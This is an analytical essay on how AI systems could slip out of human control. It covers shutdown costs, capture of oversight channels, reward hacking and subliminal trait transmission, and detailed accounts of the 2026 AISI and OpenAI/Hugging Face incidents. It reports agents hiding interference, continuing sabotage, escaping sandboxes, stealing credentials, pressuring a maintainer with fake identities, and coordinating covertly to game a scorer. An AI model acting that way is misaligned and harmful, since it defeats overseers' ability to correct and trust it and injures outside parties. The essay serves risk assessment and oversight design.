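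Failures of ordinary software show how much disruption a sudden stop can cause. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but Delta Air Lines still cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days and put its losses at $500 million. Most customers kept the product, and that autumn CrowdStrike reported that it was retaining 97% of its subscription revenue. Some customers may have stayed because switching was too much trouble, and others because they still thought CrowdStrike offered the best protection.

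Dependence can also be hard to see in advance. In October 2025, a fault in the address records of one database service disrupted Amazon's cloud in Virginia. Engineers fixed the fault within about three hours, but customers had trouble starting new virtual machines for about 11 more hours, because the system that manages the machines relied on the database and had built up a backlog it couldn't clear. A company that switched off an AI system might likewise discover that something apparently unrelated had depended on it.

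These were accidents, and a planned shutdown with a fallback ready would cause less disruption. The accidents are a better guide to an emergency, when operators may have to choose between keeping a dangerous system running and losing service immediately.

Users' attachment to a model can delay its shutdown even when a substitute is available. In August 2025, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5. Users protested, many of them because they missed the older model's warmth, and within days OpenAI brought it back for paying customers. OpenAI withdrew it again in February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users were still choosing the model each day. Users protested again, but this time OpenAI did not reverse its decision.

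The protests therefore delayed GPT-4o's retirement by about six months. The loop of use and attachment was too weak to sustain itself, probably because OpenAI no longer offered the model to everyone and most users switched to newer ones. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to retire it. A company that earned most of its income from a model might give in to its users for much longer, particularly if it had no replacement ready.

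### Does concern for a model's welfare make control harder?

People might also refuse to switch a system off because they think doing so would harm it, and a model might resist because it has learned to think the same. In *A warning about 'model welfare'* (2026), Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, argues that this is a serious danger. He says AI systems aren't conscious and that developers must not train them to act as though they were. He thinks a highly capable system that believed it had rights might be impossible to control.

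He mainly criticizes the constitution that Anthropic uses to train Claude. It states that the company doesn't know whether Claude is a moral patient (a being whose interests matter in their own right) but considers the question "live enough to warrant caution". According to Kahn, it also tells Claude that Anthropic will try to preserve the weights of retired models. EconoTimes' *Microsoft's Suleyman Says Claude Welfare Training Could Make Model Harder to Control* (2026) reports that Microsoft will not adopt similar measures.

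Anthropic treats caution about welfare as compatible with control. In the same constitution, it tells Claude not to sabotage its work or deceive the people it answers to, and to choose the most cautious option if it objects to an instruction. The company's experiments offer some support for this view, since training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AI systems reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. But the experiment tested all this material together, so the passages on welfare might have had no effect, or a harmful one that the rest outweighed.

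In one scenario from the study by Lynch and colleagues, an agent had to run a training job that it believed would remove another model's ability to withdraw consent. Claude Opus 4.6 interfered without permission in 13 of 20 runs and Opus 4.7 in two, though both told the team what they had done. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 runs and hid it in 11. Concern for a model's welfare can therefore lead an agent to override people, as Suleyman fears. But Gemini, which interfered most often, is a Google model, so Anthropic's constitution can't be the only cause.

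The experiment that would come closest to settling the dispute is to train two copies of a model, one with the welfare passages and one without, and compare how they respond to shutdown. Nobody has yet published such an experiment, and it would not measure the effect on people. If millions of users came to believe that switching off a model was wrong, they could make shutdown politically difficult whether or not the model resisted. But a promise to preserve weights might make shutdown easier for people to accept, because it would no longer seem final. A developer that keeps the weights also has to guard them.

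### What an assessor should measure

The Institute for Security and Technology counts self-preserving behaviour among seven warning signs of a loss of control. It raises its alert level as a behaviour spreads from laboratory tests to isolated cases in real use, and then to a consistent pattern across deployments. The level reflects how common resistance is, but even a rare behaviour could make one particular system very hard to stop.

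| Measurement | How to get it | Evidence of a loop |
|---|---|---|
| Time to full shutdown | Repeat a shutdown drill and time it until nothing can restart | Later drills take longer |
| Number of places where the system runs | Count machines, accounts, scheduled jobs and saved files, including any held by outsiders | New places appear after a drill |
| Services that fail without it | Switch it off for short, planned periods | The list grows faster than people can build fallbacks |

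The time to full shutdown should be measured from the decision to stop, so that it includes any hesitation by managers. If every drill takes three hours, the system is a constant obstacle to shutdown. If successive drills take one, two and then four hours, and the organisation hasn't expanded its use of the system in between, something is making each shutdown harder than the last.

The number of places matters because one missed place may be enough for a restart. A team with a 95% chance of properly cleaning each place has about a 77% chance of cleaning all of them when there are five, and about a 36% chance when there are 20. The count should include both copies the agent made as insurance and backups the organisation made for its own reasons.

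For the third measurement, a list written from memory will probably be too short, as Amazon's outage suggests. Staff should switch the system off for an hour, record what stops working, and try a full day once they have fallbacks. They should announce some drills but not others, and keep plans for the unannounced ones out of any chat or file the agent can read.

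## Testing whether oversight can be captured

If a faulty AI system weakens an oversight channel, people correct the system less, and it can then weaken the channel further. For example, a model that reviews code badly may approve a change that makes the next review worse.

Whether the loop sustains itself depends on how many new faults each undetected fault leads to and what share of the faults people find. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every two undetected faults lead to one new fault, and that people's checks then find half of the total. Ten undetected faults become 15, and the checks leave 7.5. The gain is 7.5 divided by 10, or 0.75, so the faults die out as the cycle repeats. If the checks find only 30%, 10.5 faults remain, the gain is 1.05, and the faults multiply.

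Oversight is captured when undetected faults lower the share of faults that people find. If people find 50% of faults minus one percentage point for each undetected fault, the number of faults shrinks when ten are undetected (a gain of 0.9) but grows when 20 are (a gain of 1.05). The threshold is about 17 undetected faults. A separate check that always finds a fifth of what the main check misses raises the threshold to about 33. This works only if the faults don't weaken the separate check too, so each channel needs a check that the system can't reach.

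| Channel | What capture would be | What could outlast the system | Independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records of what agents did | Logs that omit or misstate actions | False entries | Records kept where the agent can't write |
| Automated graders and AI monitors | A grader that shares or tolerates the fault | Its grades, and any model trained on them | Planted faults, and a grader from another model family |
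| Safety research done by AI | Flawed tests or misleading results | Tests and conclusions that people keep using | People repeat a sample of the work |
| Training of the next model | Faults that pass to the successor | The successor | A comparison model trained without the old model's outputs |
| Human reviewers | Reviewers whom agents deceive or overload | Approved changes and lower standards | A second reviewer who verifies identities |
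| Companies and governments | Institutions that can no longer limit AI, or no longer want to | Laws, contracts and lost skills | Outside audits of whether anyone can stop a system |

### Records, graders and monitors

An agent that deletes a log entry has hidden one action. The deletion starts a feedback loop only if the missing entry lets the agent keep access that people would otherwise have revoked, and the agent uses that access to alter more records. False entries don't multiply by themselves, but they stay false after the agent has gone and can mislead people and later agents who rely on them.

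In July 2026, an agent that Britain's AISI was testing edited its own public posts after someone challenged them. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, staff discovered its activity through an alarm about unusual network traffic leaving a test machine. Editing the posts did not affect the traffic data, which came from a separate system.

Records also have to reach people in time. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, reconstructed a typical AI developer's safeguards from public documents. One of their concerns was a 30-minute monitoring delay, because agents can do a lot in half an hour.

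The developer in the analysis uses automated monitors to flag suspicious activity, and people examine only a minority of cases in depth. Oversight therefore depends heavily on whether the monitors share the weaknesses of the systems they watch. If two monitors each miss 10% of faults and their weaknesses are unrelated, together they miss 1%, whereas two copies of the same monitor may still miss 10%.

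*When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026) describes how shared weaknesses could form a loop. AI-written code enters public repositories, and developers train the next model on those repositories. An AI reviewer could keep bad code out, but if it is tied to the model whose work it reviews, it can drift along with that model and approve its worsening code, which then becomes training data for the next model.

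The simplest check is to plant known faults in the grader's queue and count how many it catches. A falling catch rate reveals the drift even if the grader's reports look normal. People have to write some of the planted faults themselves, since a related model might produce only the kinds the grader can recognise.

### Safety research done by AI

AI agents are already good at some safety research. According to the OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Agents Surpass Humans in Alignment Research* (2026), agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 closed 97% of a performance gap in an alignment task, far more than human researchers did. The agents also found ways to cheat at the task. Developers have good reason to give such agents more work, but a flawed safety test written by a model could stay in use for years after that model is retired.

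AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* describes 297 scenarios in which models worked as research agents inside an AI company. Some of the tasks involved adjusting the behaviour of future models. None of the four Claude models tested sabotaged the research unprompted. If each scenario counts as one independent trial, this result is compatible with a true sabotage rate of up to about 1%.

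A second test resembles the loop more closely. AISI gave each model a work history in which sabotage had already begun, as might happen when one agent takes over from another. Claude Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3%, and Opus 4.7 in none.

At a rate of 7%, sabotage would survive two handovers only about once in 200 times. But a model that doesn't continue the sabotage may still leave the existing damage in place, so it also matters how often models report and repair it. When Mythos Preview did continue the sabotage after a history that included reasoning about it, what it told users disagreed with its own reasoning in 65% of cases, compared with 5% to 8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

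All four models could reliably distinguish the scenarios from real use when asked, so they might behave differently on real work. Having people repeat a random sample of the AI's research avoids this problem because the sample comes from real work.

### Habits that training rewards

Retraining is the most powerful way to correct a model, and its capture could do the most lasting harm. A fault can reach the next model because training rewards it, or because the older model generates some of the training data or writes part of the training code.

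Models trained with reinforcement learning sometimes learn to cheat, for example by finding an answer key. This is called reward hacking. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that models that learn to cheat on tasks could also start to sabotage safety work. That could create a feedback loop, because weaker safety work would let more cheating through in the next round of training.

A follow-up, *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026), gives a more mixed picture. The researchers trained a large Claude model on 80 of Anthropic's training environments that they knew were open to cheating. In simulations, the resulting model, Hacker-Opus, broke out of its test environment, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key. It was willing to tamper with its own reward function, and it repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring.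 The model from before this training never made an unauthorised attack.

But Qi and colleagues found no research sabotage, no self-preservation and no pursuit of reward beyond the current task. Reward hacking therefore doesn't always spread to sabotage of safety work. A model that pursues only its current score has no reason to shape its successor, but it could still do so by accident. If it tampered with a grader, the grader would keep rewarding the same cheating until someone repaired it.

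Flawed environments are external input if people wrote them. Any model trained in them would learn to cheat, and fixing them would remove that input. If a model that had learned to cheat wrote or approved the next set of environments, the flaws it let through would count as recycling.

Hacker-Opus appeared aligned in tests that had no clear grader, so a developer relying on ordinary behavioural tests could easily have missed the problem. Comparing it with the earlier version in the same simulations made the change obvious. Developers therefore have good reason to keep old versions of their models and to test old and new versions in settings where the model can earn a score.

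### Traits hidden in generated data

Developers also train models on text that other models have written. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that models can pick up traits from such text that nobody would notice by reading it, which they called subliminal learning. In one experiment, a "teacher" model with a preference for owls wrote sequences of numbers. A filter removed everything that wasn't a number, yet a "student" model trained on the sequences came to prefer owls too. Students also picked up misalignment from a misaligned teacher's filtered numbers, code and written reasoning.

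Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, measured how much misalignment gets through. They trained teachers to give harmful answers on one kind of task, such as medical advice, and then used them to train students on harmless questions. For the methods in which students learned from the teacher's answers to general questions, another AI model first removed any harmful ones. In tests with Llama-3.1-8B, the teachers gave harmful answers 83.3% of the time, compared with 6.7% for the original model. The students' rates depended on the method and the questions:

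| How the student learned | Trained on general questions | Trained on maths problems |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating the teacher's answers | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| Matching the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word | 71.5% | 31.8% |
| Writing its own answers, which the teacher scored | 67.2% | 24.5% |

Filtering the answers clearly isn't enough, and in the last method the student never trained on the teacher's text at all. But every student was less misaligned than its teacher, so the gain of each step was below 1. Training with an aligned teacher brought misaligned students back close to the original model's rate of misalignment. One aligned teacher therefore strongly counteracts misalignment, provided people can tell which teacher is aligned.

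*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tracked a preference for owls through ten generations of models. Each generation started as a fresh copy of Qwen2.5-7B and learned only from numbers its predecessor produced. When asked to choose an animal, the initial teachers always mentioned owls. The first generation mentioned them 55.6% of the time, and the tenth 21.1%.

Between the first and tenth generations, the rate fell by about 10% per step on average, but the decline slowed. Vo and colleagues can't say whether it would eventually reach zero or settle at a low level. Their three chains may also overstate how long traits last, because the researchers chose two of the starting teachers for producing plenty of data that passed the filter. A fourth teacher wrote mostly words instead of numbers, so little of its data passed the filter and its trait did not pass on.

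A trait could also be present without showing, which is more worrying for oversight. When the researchers removed the standing instructions used in training, the tenth-generation models never mentioned owls, but a measurement of their internal activity still detected a trace of the trait on every test question. Adding that trace to an untouched copy of the original model made it mention owls up to about a fifth of the time. An evaluator who read only the tenth generation's answers would have concluded that the trait was gone.

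### Where hidden transmission failed

Transmission through numbers fails easily. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it depended on LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on instead of all of a model's weights. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights, and it never appeared in Llama 3.1. It also mostly disappeared when the instructions in testing differed from those in training. In one case, a student model named the wolf in 50.4% of answers with matching instructions and 12.9% with no instructions, compared with a baseline of 8.9%.

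Differences between models also block this transfer. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that none of the three animal preferences tested transferred between a Qwen model and an OLMo model in either direction. For example, training OLMo on numbers from a Qwen model that preferred cats raised OLMo's rate of choosing cats only from 1.5% to 1.7%, which is within the margin of error.

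These failures are not universal. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found some transfer in every combination tested, including models with different starting weights, training data and architectures. It also found transfer after training all the weights of a small model. But transfer through numbers was much weaker between different models. Among students that beat every comparison model, the median increase in the preference was 35.3 percentage points when teacher and student were the same Pythia model, and 0.8 points when their starting weights and data order differed.

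Learning from the teacher's probabilities worked better, passing a preference between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. Tang and colleagues also cite two studies in which ordinary filtered text passed preferences between model families. Choosing an unrelated teacher is therefore a useful precaution, but preferences can still get through. Most of this evidence comes from small models and harmless preferences, so it can't establish how a tendency to weaken oversight would pass between models.

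*Beyond Owls* (2026) extends the effect to learned abilities and to backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off. One ability failed to transfer when the student was trained only on the teacher's chosen words and not its full probabilities. The student still used the right answer format every time, up from 0.1% of the time before training.

Reading the data won't reveal any of this. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) suggest examining how the data would change a model's weights. In their tests, these changes correlated with the trait they had given the teacher. The method looks promising, but they knew which trait to look for. A developer that didn't know could train two students, one with the older model's data and one without, and investigate any unexpected difference between them.

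### When a trait grows between rounds

A trait that fades at every step can't sustain itself, however well it hides. Two groups in 2026 found conditions in which traits grew.

In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models one of seven traits, including flattery, misanthropy and superstitious optimism, and trained each new model on its predecessor's outputs. When every round restarted from the original model, the traits mostly faded or held steady. Traits grew in only 12 of the 270 runs that used free-form documents. When traits did grow, the models' writing usually got worse too, and one model ended up producing little except emojis.

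Growth of the trait became common when each round continued from the previous round's weights and rewarded the latest model's answers over the original model's. Restarting each round from the original model mostly prevented this growth. The researchers intended the reward to imitate users who always prefer the newest version. Under the rule taken from the lake model, the growth is recycling, because without the trait the newer answers wouldn't differ from the original model's in that respect. But it continues only while someone keeps running the training.

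*Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang, 2026) describes a stranger case, in which a model answers with a short hint added to the request and then learns to answer the same way without the hint. The updated model becomes the teacher for the next round. The researchers used a harmless hint, such as the word "Excellent", and 20 harmful requests, all of which the model initially refused or answered safely.

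Although the model began by training on its own safe answers, it gradually stopped refusing. Phi-4's compliance with a separate set of 440 harmful requests rose from 26% to 94%, and Qwen3's rose from 31% to 97%. A hint that told the model not to help had no such effect. Even a simulated user who praised refusals raised Qwen3's compliance to as much as 64%. The problem was worse in larger models.

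The percentages come from the stage of training with the highest scores on the two harm benchmarks, so they are close to the worst result. Randomly chosen harmless questions did not cause the problem, though specially selected ones did. Complying with harmful requests is also different from undermining oversight. Oversight would have worked here, since any routine test of refusals would have revealed the change, although tests of ability would have missed it because the models' performance in maths and in following instructions held up.

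In both cases of steady growth, each round built on the previous round's weights. In the owl experiment and in most of the runs where traits faded or held steady, each round started fresh. The experiments differ in many other ways, but Roe and colleagues compared the two approaches directly in one type of training and got the same pattern. Restarting from an older, trusted model therefore looks like one of the best defences against this loop. However, the developer then has to repeat any useful training that the older model lacks.

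### Training code written by AI

A fault in code is easier to find than a trait hidden in numbers, because people can read code, but it may last longer. If a model makes a mistake in the program that filters training data or calculates rewards, the mistake can affect every later model until somebody corrects it, even models that share no weights or data with the one that made it.

Carlucci and colleagues point out that developers could miss such faults because reviewers judge each code change separately, and nobody in the published descriptions is responsible for the cumulative effect. A hundred changes could each pass review while loosening a safeguard slightly, and together weaken it more than anyone would have approved in a single change.

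None of the experiments on rewards and generated data had a model write the training code for its successor. The closest evidence is from AISI's sabotage scenarios, in which models worked on the behaviour of hypothetical future models and did not sabotage the work unprompted. Those tests looked for deliberate sabotage, but an honest mistake could do the same damage. Developers could check for both by training one small model with an old, trusted version of the code and another with the current version, then comparing the two models.

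### An agent that pressed a human reviewer

Human review is often the last check before an AI system's work takes effect. Agents can defeat it by deceiving reviewers or by producing too much work to review properly. A reviewer with ten hours a week can spend six minutes on each of 100 changes but only 36 seconds on each of 1,000. If rushed reviews miss faults, the changes needed to fix them can make the queue longer, as in van Rooyen's overloaded pipeline.

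The AISI incident of July 2026 is a real case of deception. The institute was testing seven models on a difficult cybersecurity challenge, in 122 runs. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous behaviour. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

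In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, and used several invented identities to press one of them to approve the code. When a bystander called the code malicious, the agent denied it and vouched for itself from a second account (Constantin, 2026, *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal*).

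The maintainer refused the code. AISI's security team noticed the unusual traffic on 28 July, and the institute stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm, but it warns that several cases came close to causing harm and that people's vigilance, not a technical barrier, prevented it.

The agent tried to capture a reviewer, but this isn't evidence of a self-sustaining loop. It was trying to solve its assigned challenge, and nothing suggests that it wanted to escape correction. AISI isn't sure when the agent understood that its actions were real. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led agents to believe that they couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond its limits, though other agents misbehaved even with correct instructions.

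One detail does resemble a loop. An agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, and instructions for reusing accounts and files it had left behind. Later agents found and used them. These leftovers were stored residue that helped new runs even though the runs shared no memory. But the new runs were external input, and they stopped when AISI stopped launching them. AISI then worked with GitHub, the website that hosted the project, to remove the leftovers.

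The failed attempt also strengthened oversight, because AISI is introducing monitoring that can block actions during a test and tighter limits on internet access. If the maintainer had accepted the code, it could have remained in the project after the agent was gone, and the invented identities would have had a record of accepted work for the next reviewer to see. A second reviewer who checked contributors' identities through another channel could have discovered that they were invented.

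### Companies, governments and gradual disempowerment

Companies and governments decide how much review there is and who can order a system to stop. Carlucci and colleagues treated developers' published safety policies, together with the law, as the design of a control system and found about 50 gaps or inconsistencies. The documents describe monitoring and access controls in some detail and identify someone who can widen a deployment, but they don't name anyone with the authority to narrow a deployment or to pause or restrict a system.

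The analysis concerns a generic developer, and companies may have people in these roles without saying so. But outsiders can't check a power that no document assigns to anyone. An institution could also lose that power slowly, as staff get used to granting exceptions, without any AI system trying to take it.

Jan Kulveit and colleagues make a broader version of this argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. AI could take over more and more of these roles. Competition would push even organisations with doubts to replace people, since rivals that did so first would have lower costs.

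As institutions came to need people less, people would have less influence over them. A strike achieves little if machines can do the work, and a government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to listen to wage earners. Losses in one area would then spread to others. For example, companies could use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, and weaker laws would let them replace people faster. People might be unable to recover their influence even though no AI system had ever sought power.

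If the argument is right, the loss of control would continue even after any particular AI system was gone. Replacing a faulty model with a better one would not help, and might speed up the loss, because institutions would need people even less.

Critics doubt that influence depends so heavily on work. Retired people do little paid work, yet they keep their savings and votes, and many governments treat them well. Property and voting rights might protect everyone else in the same way. Defenders can reply that retired people live in states that still need the rest of the population, and that rights last only as long as somebody enforces them.

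Others see the problem as a result of failed alignment, not a separate risk, because AI systems that did what people wanted could warn them about their loss of influence and help prevent it. But each company's AI could serve that company faithfully while all of them together produced a result nobody wanted, much as competing fishing fleets can empty a sea they all depend on.

The argument is more convincing about the direction of the pressure than about its strength, because it includes no estimate of the gain and people who notice they are losing influence may organise while they still have some. In the zero-inflow test, the external input is each new decision to hand work to AI. The loop would be self-sustaining only if people's influence kept falling after those decisions stopped, because earlier decisions had already changed laws and habits.

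Governments could look for early signs of capture by recording how often officials overrule AI recommendations. A falling rate could mean that the recommendations have improved or that officials have stopped checking them. An outside auditor could tell which by planting a few recommendations known to be wrong and counting how many the officials reject.

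## What remained after each clean-up: the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of 2026

Most of the evidence on the four loops comes from experiments, which test one loop at a time and end on schedule. In the summer of 2026, agents at OpenAI got around the limits on their training and tests for nearly ten weeks. Staff repaired the parts of the problem they noticed and restarted the agents. The incident is therefore an unusually good real case for the zero-inflow test, which checks whether a process continues once people stop feeding it.

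Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) covers events from April to the end of July. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) concentrates on 7 to 13 July, when the agents attacked Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates the risks of advanced AI, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

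### The first message board

OpenAI meant most of these agents to work alone, but it gave them all access to a shared service for installing software. On 12 May, an agent in training couldn't find a file it needed, so it left a note on the service asking other agents to upload the file. Other agents found the note and added their own, and the service became a message board. By 26 May, agents had used information from the board to reach the internet, which they were not supposed to do.

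OpenAI had several chances to stop this. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using the board, along with cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, an alert led responders to an evaluation whose agents were using the service to exchange messages, but the on-call staff saw no need to stop the run. By then, agents had gained administrator access to the service.

The agents used the service so heavily that it crashed on 4 July. OpenAI took it offline the next day, revoked the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt version running by 6 July. The rebuild wiped the message board as a side effect, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The leaders in charge of the response did not know about the board or understand its significance, although other people in the company had seen it.

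The repairs also didn't remove the agents' reason for cheating. Many of them were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to break into software through a specific weakness. Some of the tasks are impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board in July, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

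### A new board within a day

OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July. The first agents in the investigators' data started at about 21:00 that evening, and by 16:00 the next day agents had made a new message board. That night, an agent that didn't know about this board started a second one, which became much more popular.

Within three hours, 53 agents had posted on the second board, and within six hours, 76 had. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. If that means at least 20,000, no more than 6% took part.

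The agents on the board soon worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task without solving it. They kept going because they believed an automated scorer would read the record of their work and reject an answer obtained by cheating. OpenAI's scorer did not check how answers were obtained, so their first method would have worked.

Over the next few days, agents tried to find out how the scorer worked and how to fool it. They thought Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, might hold clues. About 700 agents joined the attack on the company. They gained high-level access to several of its systems and took some private data and code.

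### What fed the process and what stayed behind

OpenAI would have run its evaluations whether or not a message board existed, so the runs were external input. Every agent also worked within a computing budget that OpenAI had set.

Notes, tools, research files and stolen credentials stayed on the board after the agents that posted them had stopped. The accounts that agents had created for themselves also remained on the service.

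Habits learned in training also remained, though they were less visible. The model behind most of the attack was an internal research prototype that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. Part of its training took place while the first message board existed. Some agents that cheated or used improvised channels during training were rewarded, which reinforced the behaviour.

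OpenAI later searched the agents' written reasoning from one of the training runs. It found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication had stayed roughly constant, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data with other agents, had risen sharply. This habit was stored in the model's weights, so wiping the board on 6 July could not remove it.

It is unclear how much this habit contributed to the new boards. The agents that started the first board in May had no earlier board to learn from, and the agents in July had the same opportunity and a similar reason to take it. A better test would be to train a second copy of the model without a message board and give it the same tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model, accounted for about 5% of the agents involved in the attack. Nobody has published how many agents of each model OpenAI launched, so this share doesn't show that GPT-5.6 Sol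 was less inclined to join.

New agents found the board and continued its projects. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) describes how the agent that founded the main board handed its work to a new agent as its own budget ran down. The successor had the same task and a much larger budget, and it sent hundreds of assignments to other agents. Investigators picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that traced back to the successor.

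Newcomers joined the attack readily. Of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was growing, more than 90% took part. A few refused because they considered it unethical. But in about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a person, and none did.

This recycling was more limited than a lake's, because the board could draw in only agents that OpenAI had already launched. Without new runs, the number of participants would have fallen to zero as their budgets ran out, but the messages and access material could have stayed on the service indefinitely for later agents to find.

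### What happened when many runs ended

At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at the same time, including the main coordinators of the attack. Activity on the board then fell steeply. The investigators think something outside these agents ended their runs, but they don't know what.

This was the closest the incident came to a natural zero-inflow test, and the result suggests that the activity depended on OpenAI's runs. It wasn't a clean test, because other runs continued and the attack had produced little of use against the scorer. The remaining agents could still do harm, and on 13 July they downloaded four of Hugging Face's private code repositories before the company shut them out.

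Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company revoked and replaced the affected credentials and tightened the controls on its clusters of machines. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the agents had built a "self-respawning fleet" of programs on eleven machines. Deleting the programs one by one would not have stopped them, so the company had to wipe and rebuild a core cluster.

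The fleet could renew itself without new agents, so in a narrow sense it passed the zero-inflow test. But it would probably have done little without new agents to send it commands. OpenAI's report describes programs on Hugging Face's machines that carried out agents' commands, and doesn't mention an AI model running there.

### A different model finds the leftovers

OpenAI still didn't know that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and it left the main message board in place. Some agents rediscovered the board after 13 July and adopted a method that the first group had invented for proving who had written a message.

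On 19 July, agents based on a different internal model found access material that earlier agents had left in the shared service. They used it to regain administrator access, then took full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. The model came from the same family as OpenAI's next model, Astra, but its later stages of training, which shape much of a model's behaviour, were different.

This is the most convincing evidence of persistence in the incident. The access material could be used after the agents that obtained it had stopped running, and by agents that didn't share all their habits. Semafor's *OpenAI hack shows emergent AI risks* (2026) describes the agents as "handing off their efforts" to two later generations. That description fits the board's founder, which briefed its successor directly, better than it fits the events of 19 July. OpenAI's account of that day describes agents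 recovering what others had left, which can happen without an intended handover.

The agents may not have needed the leftover material. On the same day, agents in a separate run gained deep access to OpenAI's systems by exploiting a recently published flaw. Clearing the material in time might only have delayed the agents that used it, since they could have looked for another way in.

### How OpenAI ended it

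OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert shortly after noon UTC on 19 July. About five and a half hours later, responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs. The next day, they disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. They also found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, which helped them connect the two companies' investigations.

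OpenAI then rebuilt the compromised cluster and removed the shared service from the agents' environment. By 23 July, staff had locked down the weights of the family of research models and reported that all work with the family had stopped. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped training and running the main model and any derived from it. Four days later, it found that another checkpoint, or saved version, from the same family was still in light use, and shut it down.

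| Interruption | What went | What stayed | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–7 July | First message board, agents' credentials, some security flaws | Impossible tasks, shared service, trained-in habits | New boards on 8 July |
| 12–13 July | Many runs, access to Hugging Face | Main board, access material, other runs | A different model regained administrator access on 19 July |
| 19–29 July | ExploitGym runs, boards, agents' accounts, shared service, use of the model family | Weights in restricted storage | No return in OpenAI's August account |

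The last clean-up removed so much at once that we can't tell which measure mattered most. Stopping the runs was enough to stop the agents. Removing the boards, accounts and access material made it harder for later agents to resume the work, and locking down the weights kept the habits learned in training out of use.

The extra checkpoint turned up six days after the model family had supposedly been shut down. Nothing in OpenAI's report suggests that an agent hid it. The discovery shows that a large company can easily lose track of where its models are running, even when it is looking for them.

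### Did anything keep itself going?

The published accounts contain no evidence that an agent copied its weights to another machine. Agents did use other people's computers, including a workspace belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal, and stored files in a stranger's account on another service. But there is no sign that they ran a model on any of these machines or obtained lasting computing power of their own. As far as anyone has shown, no agent launched another agent like itself, so the reproduction number was zero.

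The evidence is weakest for the days when the agents had the most access. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face*, Cotra said that the agents she studied apparently lacked permission to launch new agents, but that the agents of 19 July might have had it. The independent investigation ended with the events of 13 July, so only OpenAI's own account covers later events. OpenAI says that it shut the later agents down soon after they gained control of the cluster.

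On this evidence, the loss of control was not self-sustaining, but it could restart, and OpenAI made that possible by resuming ordinary work. An assessor who checked only whether activity stopped during the pause of 5 to 7 July would have concluded that the clean-up had succeeded.

The speed of the return could be a sign of hysteresis. In May, the agents used the service to reach the internet two weeks after the first note on the board. After the July restart, agents reached the internet on the first night, even though OpenAI had closed some of the old routes. If the same amount of work had become more dangerous, returning to normal operations would not have been enough to restore control.

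But the workload was different. OpenAI launched a very large batch of agents in July, gave many of them impossible tasks and let some run for days. The models had also received more training. Any of these differences could explain the faster return, and OpenAI hasn't published a comparison that separates them.

### Did the agents want more than a passing score?

In July, before the main investigations appeared, several experts objected to calling the agents rogue. Alan Woodward told Scientific American that this was not really a case of AI "running amok". Another expert, quoted in Haggstrom's *Going rogue*, said the models had not developed their own agenda. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's analysis, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

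The August findings support the sceptics about the agents' original aim. The investigators used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. The AI classed 97 as interested in the scorer or its code. If an agent's only aim was to pass the test, it had no reason to continue after submitting its answer.

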